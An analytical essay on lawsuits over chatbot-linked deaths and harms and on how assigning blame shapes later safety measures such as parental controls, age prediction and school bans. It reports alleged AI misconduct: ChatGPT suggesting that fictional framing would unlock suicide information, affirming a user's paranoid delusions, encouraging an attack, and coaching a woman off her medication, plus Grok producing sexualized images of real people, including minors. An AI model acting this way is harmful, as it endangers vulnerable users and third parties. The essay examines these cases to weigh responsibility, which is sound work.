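| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | Away from OpenAI |
| Section 230 bars the claims | Nobody |

The first argument is the misuse defence. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* quotes OpenAI listing "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible faults. Lawyers often plead every version of a defence to avoid losing one, but "unforeseeable" is hard to believe here, because a company that forbids users to discuss suicide has foreseen that some will. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

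OpenAI also relied on its terms of service, which state that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk", according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. Such a clause is a poor defence against a 16-year-old's family, since courts generally let minors back out of contracts.

OpenAI makes a stronger misuse argument when it says that Raine got past ChatGPT's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was building a character. A user who deliberately gets around a safeguard bears more responsibility than one who never meets any. But a safeguard is not worth much if the product explains how to get around it, and *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 that Raine had got the idea from ChatGPT, which told him that it could provide such information for writing or "world-building".

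The rule on parental permission moves some blame to the parents without openly accusing them. OpenAI did not check whether Raine had permission, and it offered no parental controls until after he died. During the lawsuit, it asked the family for lists of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years and everyone who attended his memorial services. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the requests "despicable". The list of supervisors could help OpenAI find witnesses to Raine's earlier condition, a legitimate question in the case, but it would also help a lawyer blame the adults around him.

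OpenAI's most serious argument concerns Raine's earlier illness. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the company's statement that Raine had reported "multiple significant risk factors for self-harm" from the years before he used ChatGPT. He reported them before there was a lawsuit, so he had no legal motive to exaggerate. His account gives a jury reason to doubt that he would have lived without the chatbot. But the chatbot could still be one cause among several, and Kaley's jury held Meta liable despite evidence of an unhappy home.

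The referrals to help are harder to judge. A hundred is a large number, but there were also 377 flagged messages, and nobody outside the case can tell which referrals followed which messages. A referral also does little if ChatGPT's next reply returns to the subject that prompted it.

OpenAI also defended the launch, telling the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This contradicts the Raines. OpenAI's records of which tests it ran, how long the test conversations lasted and what it did about the failures should show who is right.

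### The family's reply and the sealed conversations

In a statement to CNBC, Edelson accused OpenAI of ignoring "all of the damning facts", including the hurried launch and the two changes to the model's instructions. He also said the company was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work. This is an effective reply to the misuse defence, but it does not address the evidence that Raine was ill before he used the chatbot.

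Each side accuses the other of leaving out important parts of the story. The full transcripts could settle some of that dispute, because they would show whether the referrals became rarer over the months and who first suggested describing the questions as fiction. OpenAI had filed the transcripts under seal. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. The family thus wanted most of the record open, even though the seal might protect its privacy.

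The Raine case is still pending. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, so one judge handles their shared questions. The Raines had opposed the coordination. Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

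By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, and a central question was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it is a service, and product liability law mostly does not cover services. If Schulman agrees, the Raines could lose their strict-liability claims. They could still sue for negligence but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

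In a newer case, Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers, and did not end the conversation or alert anyone when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026) that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count alone is weak evidence, because both words are common in discussions of Greek ethics.

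Habib says the family never worried because they believed his son was completely safe with ChatGPT. A company's lawyers could call that inattention. The family's lawyers can answer that parents have no reason to supervise schoolwork and questions about faith unless someone warns them, and that OpenAI was responsible for giving that warning.

### When the user kills someone else

Most of OpenAI's arguments against the Raines would not work against someone who never used ChatGPT. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself at their home in Connecticut. According to Fortune (2025), her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that the chatbot had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Soelberg had posted many of his chats online. When he wrote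 that his mother had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT replied as if this were true.

Adams accepted no terms of service and misused nothing, so OpenAI can't blame her as a user. But it can blame her son, Soelberg, who killed her. Police reports about his drinking and suicide threats went back to 2018. A jury that holds OpenAI partly responsible might still give him the larger share of the blame, as the Florida jury did with the driver in the Tesla case.

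Soelberg's own estate has also sued OpenAI, in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to treat the suit over his mother's death as grounds for dismissing this one, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He reasoned that the two cases involved different alleged harms, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Soelberg is therefore a victim in this case and the killer in the other. Both can be true, since a person can be dangerous to others because something has made him ill, but lawyers for the two estates have reason to describe him very differently.

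In April 2025, a gunman at Florida State University killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded several other people. The accused man had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and the timing of an attack. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

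American law initially favours OpenAI because people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist who should recognise that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company can answer that it is not a therapist, and that very many people ask about guns and harm no one.

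But the widow's side also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI's argument about warnings does not really address that claim, because a company can be careless about its product's responses to a user even if it has no duty to call the police.

It is also unclear whether a company "knows" about a message that only its software has processed. If no employee read the Florida conversations, OpenAI has some basis for saying that nobody at the company knew of the danger.

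### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, which it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided that the account did not meet their threshold for doing so, which was a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, including her mother, her younger brother and five pupils at the local secondary school.

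Families filed the first seven suits in April, alleging that OpenAI had failed to report her and had given her a dangerously defective product. Plaintiffs in later suits claim that officials in charge of public relations, including the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, overrode the safety team's recommendation to refer the account to the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the plaintiffs can prove it, the decision not to report her will look more like a choice to protect the company's image than a mistaken judgement about risk.

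Boggs noted that courts held defendants liable for helping a criminal when they knew of that particular person's dangerous tendency. OpenAI staff knew enough about Van Rootselaar to ban her. The ban also weakens the company's position because it shows that somebody thought the account was dangerous, yet she needed only a new account to get around it.

The families' case still has difficulties. Violent writing does not always mean the writer is planning violence, and a company that reported all of it would send the police to many harmless people and discourage others from talking about their thoughts. The families must also show that a report in June 2025 would have led the police to prevent a shooting eight months later.

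Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the account. Thompson's warning about leaders who take responsibility applies to such letters. Altman accepted that the company should have acted differently, but he did not say in the letter who had decided against calling the police, and OpenAI continued to fight the suits.

The public may soon be able to check some of these claims against the chat logs. OpenAI wanted the logs to stay sealed, but on 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released five days later, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The government of British Columbia, which is also suing OpenAI for negligence, opposed the sealing. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded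 to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". On that view, ChatGPT's replies matter as well as whether OpenAI should have called the police.

### Adults who followed medical advice

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI over medical advice that he describes as dangerous, inaccurate and often mixed with spiritual guidance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice caused him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In October 2026, the parents of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle sued over her death from an epileptic seizure. She had asked ChatGPT about taking less of her medication because it seemed to slow her thinking. Over several weeks, the chatbot allegedly encouraged her and drew up a plan, and by the end she was taking no medication.

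Both users were adults who needed no parental supervision, and neither hid their purpose from the chatbot. They asked about their health, which is an ordinary use of a chatbot, so OpenAI would struggle to call it misuse. It would most naturally blame the users' own judgement. It can say that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, that its terms tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth, and that a person with chest pain or epilepsy should see a doctor. Jurors in the mock-jury experiment had little sympathy for the man who ignored a warning on an AI-written diet plan, and were reluctant to blame the deployer.

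That defence depends on how the advice sounded. Users can easily forget a general warning in the terms of service when the chatbot confidently answers a question about their own symptoms, especially in the language of their faith. Much of the fault is the pastor's if ChatGPT told him to see a doctor and he refused, but if it told him that he could wait, he was following the product's advice.

Causation is usually easier to investigate in these medical cases than in a suicide. Doctors know roughly how much earlier treatment improves a patient's chances and how stopping a medicine affects the risk of a seizure. Experts could still argue that a patient who disliked a drug might have stopped taking it anyway, but they would be disputing a familiar medical question.

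### What OpenAI told parents

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced their own suits. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they filed separately, so judges in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main accusation in the October suits as deception. The attorneys general say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. They say this false appearance of safety came from several things, including the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+. A second accusation is that OpenAI collected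 children's data without proper consent or enough effort to find out which users were children. Iowa also makes a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

A parent who did not check the conversations may look negligent in a wrongful-death case, but in the states' account, that parent relied on a company that said its product was suitable for a 13-year-old. Habib's belief that his son was "totally safe" would then be evidence against OpenAI.

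The states can also win by proving that OpenAI misled people. They don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest question in the Raine case. New Mexico won the first phase of its case against Meta in a similar way. But such a verdict would not settle who was responsible for a death, and penalties normally go to the state instead of the bereaved.

The states' broadest examples are their weakest. A company can change its corporate structure without deceiving parents about a chatbot, and a judge may dismiss words such as "trustworthy" as ordinary advertising. An age rating is more specific, and a parent deciding whether to allow an app may well rely on it. In November 2025, before these suits, OpenAI wrote that it had "safeguards in place to help people, especially teens, when conversations turn sensitive".

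### The best argument on each side

The families' best argument is that OpenAI had both a warning and the means to act on it. Its software had flagged hundreds of messages in Raine's case, and its employees had banned Van Rootselaar. Novelists and the makers of 1990s video games never had both. The argument is strong when a warning reached the company in time, but it does not help much in the Florida case if the gunman's questions looked ordinary when he asked them.

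OpenAI's best argument in the suicide cases is that a death after a series of terrible conversations doesn't prove the chatbot caused it, because the person might have died anyway. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their chats, and some of them would die even if the chatbot made no difference, or if it helped most of the others. But the same figure makes it harder for OpenAI to say that it could not have foreseen a user like Raine.

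A jury could accept both arguments, because the first is about fault and the second is about cause. A family that proved only fault would lose. The evidence made public so far supports the Raines' claim that OpenAI mishandled a known danger more strongly than their claim that their son would otherwise have lived. But the law does not require certainty about cause, and ChatGPT may have removed one of his better chances of survival by discouraging him from letting his family find out.

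The table gives the position in early December 2026. "Not clear" means that no detailed defence to that suit is known.

| Case and harm | User | Whom the plaintiff blames | Whom or what the defendant blames | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia: suicide | Boy of 14 | Character.AI, its founders, Google | Nobody in particular: Character.AI relied on free speech, and Google denied any role | Settled |
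| Raine: suicide | Boy of 16 | OpenAI, Altman, unnamed employees and investors | Raine's misuse, earlier illness, people who ignored him | Pending in California |
| Habib: suicide | Boy of 15 | OpenAI | Not clear | Pending in California |
| Adams: killing by her son | Man of 56 | OpenAI, Microsoft | Not clear | Pending in California |
| Soelberg: suicide after the killing | The same man | OpenAI, Altman | Not clear; OpenAI first objected to the overlap with the Adams case | Pending; judge refused to dismiss or pause it |
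| Florida State University: two deaths | Accused gunman | OpenAI | The gunman, whose plans it says it could not have known | Pending; OpenAI has asked for dismissal |
| Tumbler Ridge: eight deaths | Woman of 18 | OpenAI, Altman | Not clear; OpenAI disputes the account of its internal decision | Pending; judge has ordered release of most chat logs |
| Florida pastor: pulmonary embolism | Adult man | OpenAI | Not clear | Filed in California |
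| Seattle: fatal seizure | Woman of 31 | OpenAI | Not clear | Filed October 2026 |
| Nine US states: deception about safety | The public, especially children | OpenAI | Not clear | Pending in nine state courts |

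## How accounts of blame lead to safety measures

A lawsuit over a death decides who pays for it, but blame also affects everyone who uses the product afterwards, because people expect whoever caused a problem to change something. The political scientist Deborah Stone developed this idea in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She argued that people who disagree about a public problem tell competing stories about its cause, and that each story assigns responsibility to someone. Those held responsible may have to stop what they are doing, act more carefully, compensate the victims or accept punishment.

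### Stone's causal stories

Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists Stone's four kinds of story: accidental, inadvertent, mechanical and intentional. They differ in whether anyone controlled the action and whether anyone wanted the result. All four could describe the chatbot that gave a fifteen-year-old a dangerous diet:

| Kind of story | What happened | What should follow |
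|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A freak error that nobody could have prevented | Nothing, or help for the victim |
| Inadvertent | The developer meant well but tested too little | More testing |
| Mechanical | The software did what its makers had trained it to do, which was to please the user | A different design |
| Intentional | Managers knew of the danger and released the model anyway | Punishment |

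People accused of harm usually say it was an accident, while their accusers argue that it was intentional. Programmers, for example, call an error a bug, and the Raines' lawyers began to allege intentional misconduct.

People can also start with a remedy and choose an account of blame that supports it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Establishing Causality* describes causal stories as a tool for persuading policymakers to adopt a specific solution. A group that has wanted age limits for years will naturally describe a new death as a failure to keep a child off an app. So when a story and a measure appear together, the story may have led to the measure, or the measure's supporters may have chosen the story.

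### From blame to measures

Stone's theory applies to AI harms roughly as follows:

| Who or what gets the blame | Who must change | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The user | Terms of use, warnings, account bans |
| Families | The parent | Parental controls, parental consent |
| Developers and deployers | The company | Design duties, testing, liability |
| Access itself | Whoever controls access, such as a company or a school | Age limits, school bans |

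Many measures fit more than one row. The Meta settlement has terms for the company, parents and teenagers, and video game makers were responsible for providing age ratings that parents were responsible for enforcing. But if the table is right, the party people blame should be the party that has to act, and this can be tested against events whose dates are known.

### OpenAI after the Raine suit

The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 and blamed decisions made inside the company. OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) the same day, citing "recent heartbreaking cases". In the post, it admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might name a suicide hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later. It promised to fix this and to add parental controls.

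A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set a one-month deadline for the controls and said the work had "already been underway". The announcement did not mention the Raines. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the plans an attempt to "shift the debate", according to Al Jazeera's *OpenAI announces parental controls for ChatGPT after teen's suicide*.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the launch of parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September. A parent and teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent will be notified.

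A suit that blamed the developer led, within five weeks, to a measure that depends on parents. The teenager must also agree to it, and a teenager who is hiding his distress from his family has a good reason to refuse. The prediction fails here because OpenAI received most of the blame and also chose the measure.

Age prediction gives OpenAI more of the work of protecting minors. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI justified the system by saying it puts "teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom" when they conflict. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the system's release on 20 January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the user's stated age. Users classified as minors get a restricted version, and adults misclassified as minors can have the restrictions removed by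 sending a selfie to a verification company.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to release its age prediction system. It was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT at the time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026). A company that plans to offer erotica to adults has to keep children away from it, even if no one has blamed the company for a death.

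OpenAI expanded its alerts to parents in July 2026, when it began telling them if it had banned their teenager's linked account for violent activity. The Tumbler Ridge families blame the company for not telling the police about a user it had banned, but the new alert goes to a parent, and only if the accounts are linked.

### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI made its first changes on the day Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. The changes were meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Garcia blamed the company, and the company changed its product, as predicted in the table.

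A year later, Character.AI went much further. On 29 October 2025, it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, they could chat for two hours a day. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the ban would affect about 10 per cent of the company's 20 million users.

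Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". That reasoning moves the blame from the chatbot's design to teenagers' access to it. If a chatbot can harm a child while every filter works, better filters will not solve the problem. This is a surprising concession from a company that families are suing over its filters, though it also places less blame on the engineers who built them.

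The day before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a federal ban on AI companions for minors. Character.AI is unlikely to have planned its change in a day, but it may have anticipated such laws. Both measures require the company to find out which users are under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that the announcement had raised questions about how the company would do that.

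### Two California bills

In September 2025, California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. One, SB 243, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human and to follow safety rules when a user shows signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, according to a list the California Governor's Office (2025) published on 13 October. He vetoed the other bill, AB 1064, the same day.

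AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* explains. The state attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation. In his veto message, Newsom supported the bill's aim but objected to "such broad restrictions". He wrote that California could not prepare young people for a world full of AI by "preventing their use of these tools altogether".

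Both bills required companies to act, but there was a dispute over whether AB 1064 imposed a design duty or a ban. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote it, said it would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). On that reading, a company could keep serving children once it had made its chatbot safe enough. Newsom feared that no company could meet that condition and that the bill would therefore end up banning chatbots for minors.

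OpenAI's statements support his reading of the bill's effect. The company has admitted that its safeguards can fail in long conversations, so it would struggle to show that its chatbot is not foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm. Supporters of the bill can still argue that the veto was wrong, because a company that cannot meet this condition should not offer the product to children.

### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

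On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI within hours of each other. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, describes the terms. New York banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14, and let high-school students use a few approved tools. Los Angeles stopped all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year. New York's ban affects nearly 600,000 students, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

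Schools have to enforce these bans, although hardly anyone blames schools for chatbot harms. The companies do not have to change anything. Stone's theory allows for this, since people who offer to fix a problem can also gain authority from a story about its cause.

The deaths in the lawsuits were probably not the main reason for the bans. Klein attributes the restrictions to concern about "overreliance on technology". New York's ban also stops just short of the ages at which Sewell Setzer (14), Mathias Habib (15) and Adam Raine (16) died. Martina Meijer, a New York teacher who wants the ban extended, pointed out that high-school students are "extremely vulnerable" and that even adults use chatbots as free therapy.

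Both districts had also banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, well before the first lawsuit over a chatbot death. New York's schools chancellor dropped the ban by May 2023. In March 2026, the district proposed rules leaving most decisions about student use to individual teachers. After parents and teachers objected, it delayed the rules, and the current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark". A local campaign explains the change in policy better than any new finding about who was at fault.

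### Grok in January 2026

At the end of December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. According to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 9 January, or roughly 250,000 a day, and 23,000 of them probably depicted minors.

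In this case, unlike the suicide cases, the user and the victim were different people. The users asked for the images on purpose, so an account that blames them is much more plausible than one that blames a teenager in distress. The sequence below mostly follows *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

| January 2026 | X and xAI | Governments |
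|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | X warns users that it will punish those who prompt Grok to make illegal content | Paris prosecutors say they will investigate; India demands a report on what X has done |
| 5 | No change to Grok | Ofcom, the UK regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 | No change to Grok | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok |
| 9 | Only paying subscribers may make images on X | Three US senators ask Apple and Google to enforce their app-store rules |
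| 10–11 | | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok |
| 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 | X stops the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 15 | The separate Grok app still makes nude images of real people | Canada's privacy commissioner extends an investigation to xAI |

X's first response was purely about users. In its statement of 3 January, it said that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as a legal scholar recounts in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The scholar added that it was unclear whether X had acted against anyone. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the company offered no apology for how Grok worked. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.)

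Restricting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January was still consistent with blaming users. Payment records make subscribers easier to identify and punish, but the restriction did not protect a woman whose picture a subscriber had chosen. Musk meanwhile called the efforts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026).

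Most regulators asked about the company rather than its users. Ofcom (2026) said it would examine whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, taken steps to stop people in the UK from seeing illegal images, and removed such images quickly. These questions did not depend on what any particular user had asked for. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

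A few officials blamed users. Ireland's communications minister, Patrick O'Donovan, broke with the rest of his government by saying that users were responsible, not X. Others blamed both users and companies. Malaysia announced investigations of individual users and legal action against X and xAI. Britain already had a law making it a crime to create or request such images, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

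On 14 January, X changed the product. It said "technological measures" now prevented all users, including paying subscribers, from making such edits, according to DW. X also blocked users from making images of real people in underwear and similar clothing in places where that is illegal. Its account of the problem had hardly changed, however. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that X still promised "appropriate action against accounts that violate our X Rules".

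X could evidently have made this change at any time, but did so only after eleven days of demands. This fits Stone's theory if the story that matters is the one told by people with power over the company, since X's own story about users never required it to change the product. But a country-wide block, a possible fine and a new investigation in California all came within five days, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which was decisive. Andrews, in *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*, notes only that the change came shortly after California's investigation began.

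The change was also incomplete. According to Futurism, Grok's separate app and website were still producing nude images of real people on 15 January. That day, Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued xAI over fake images of her. The company countersued, alleging that she had violated its terms of service. A company can therefore sue someone who appears in such images under terms that seem aimed at the people who make them.

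Ofcom's investigation has moved slowly. On 3 February it decided that xAI, which built the model, was outside its jurisdiction, leaving only the case against X, which ran the social network. On 14 October it narrowed that case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, and it has not reached a decision, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

### Take-up of parental controls

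A parental control can work only if parents turn it on. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Family Online Safety Institute and the pollster Ipsos, 47 per cent of parents said they fully used the controls they had, Fortune (2025) reported. Usage data from individual apps suggest far lower rates. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had the supervision setting on, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the *Washington Post* (via Social Media Today). The Hill reported a figure below 1 per cent for Snapchat.

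Parents answering a survey may count a phone's screen-time limit as a parental control, while an app's records show only the use of its own tool. Parents also tend to overstate how closely they supervise their children. The apps' figures are therefore a better guide to whether many families would use a tool inside ChatGPT.

Take-up has grown since then. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026) says that the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but does not give the number. A doubling from 5 per cent would still leave nine in ten unsupervised. In August 2026, a psychologist testifying for Tennessee in its lawsuit against Meta said that take-up of Instagram's parental controls for teenagers was very low (Swift, *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities*,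 2026). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported "encouraging engagement" from families in February 2026 but gave no figures.

Supervision may also do less than parents hope. Meta surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents in an internal study, Project MYST. New Mexico's lawyers obtained the study for the state's trial. It found no association between parental supervision and how well teenagers managed their attention to social media, according to The American Bazaar. A witness told the jury that parental involvement had little effect on problematic use, the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study* reported.

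A survey cannot fully support the witness's conclusion. Parents often become stricter because a child already has a problem, which would hide any benefit from the rules. The finding is still awkward for Meta, because its executives told the Tennessee jury that the company had responded to concerns about problematic use partly by adding parental controls (MLex (2026)).

### Errors in age assurance

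Age assurance means any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, and it can fail in two ways. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's system classed minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system has also put adults in the version for teenagers, and that some of those adults resent having to prove their age.

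When a service estimates users' ages, missing fewer minors tends to mean wrongly flagging more adults as minors, and vice versa. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and that it misses 12 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults (an invented figure). Then 12,000 minors get the adult version, while 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults get the teenage version, so about one in three people using the teenage version is an adult. The company could catch more minors by flagging anyone it is unsure about, but many more adults would then have to send in a selfie to prove their age.

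OpenAI says it chooses the restricted version when it is unsure of a user's age, but testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, did not find this. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, writing about puberty and middle-school homework and finally stating that they were 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

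The test may be somewhat unfair because the system also uses how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. An adult tester on a new account does not behave as a real 13-year-old would over several months. But a user's plain statement of age ought to make the company at least unsure that the user is an adult.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it applies automatically to users it believes are 13 to 17 (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in the weeks before the launch, so it repeated the same prompts afterwards. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk".

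ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay and was more likely than before to tell teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among replies that clinical reviewers thought should mention a crisis service, the share that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent.

The alerts to parents mostly failed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in conversations lasting up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The four alerts that did arrive were all for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI later disclosed that its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which is too long for a parent who links accounts because of a crisis that evening. The delay could explain some of the failures, though Fowler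 reports others well after that period.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the launch caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks. The institute also has interests on both sides. It takes money from AI companies, including some whose products it tests, while Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 and advised OpenAI on its first parental controls. Its reports of missing alerts depend least on its credibility, because any parent with two accounts can repeat the test.

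### Other explanations for which measures win

Legislators passed the two California bills in the same month, after the same deaths, and both bills placed duties on companies. Because blame was much the same for both, it cannot explain why the governor signed only one.

Supporters of AB 1064, including Common Sense Media in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), blame lobbying for the bill's veto. An advocacy group cited in WIND-AM's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* says technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million fighting the measures in the first six months of the session. Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reports that industry groups also ran social media advertisements urging a veto.

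Legislators had already narrowed the bill by removing provisions that opponents disliked, according to California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), so lobbying probably had some effect. It is harder to tell whether Newsom would have signed the bill without lobbying, since he may simply have thought it was too broad. Comparing similar bills in other states could help answer this. If lobbying is decisive, strict bills should pass more often where companies spend little on lobbying, even if parents there blame the companies no more than Californians do.

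Free-speech law leads to a different prediction. American courts tend to reject laws that keep minors from particular content, as they did with California's video game law, so American legislators are likely to prefer disclosure rules, and outright bans are likely to be more common abroad. The Grok case fits fairly well. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot within two weeks, while no American regulator tried to. The US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech", according to Lawfare. School bans fit too, since students can still use a chatbot elsewhere when a district restricts its own devices. Because every government saw much the same images from Grok, differences between their responses are better evidence about law and politics than about blame.

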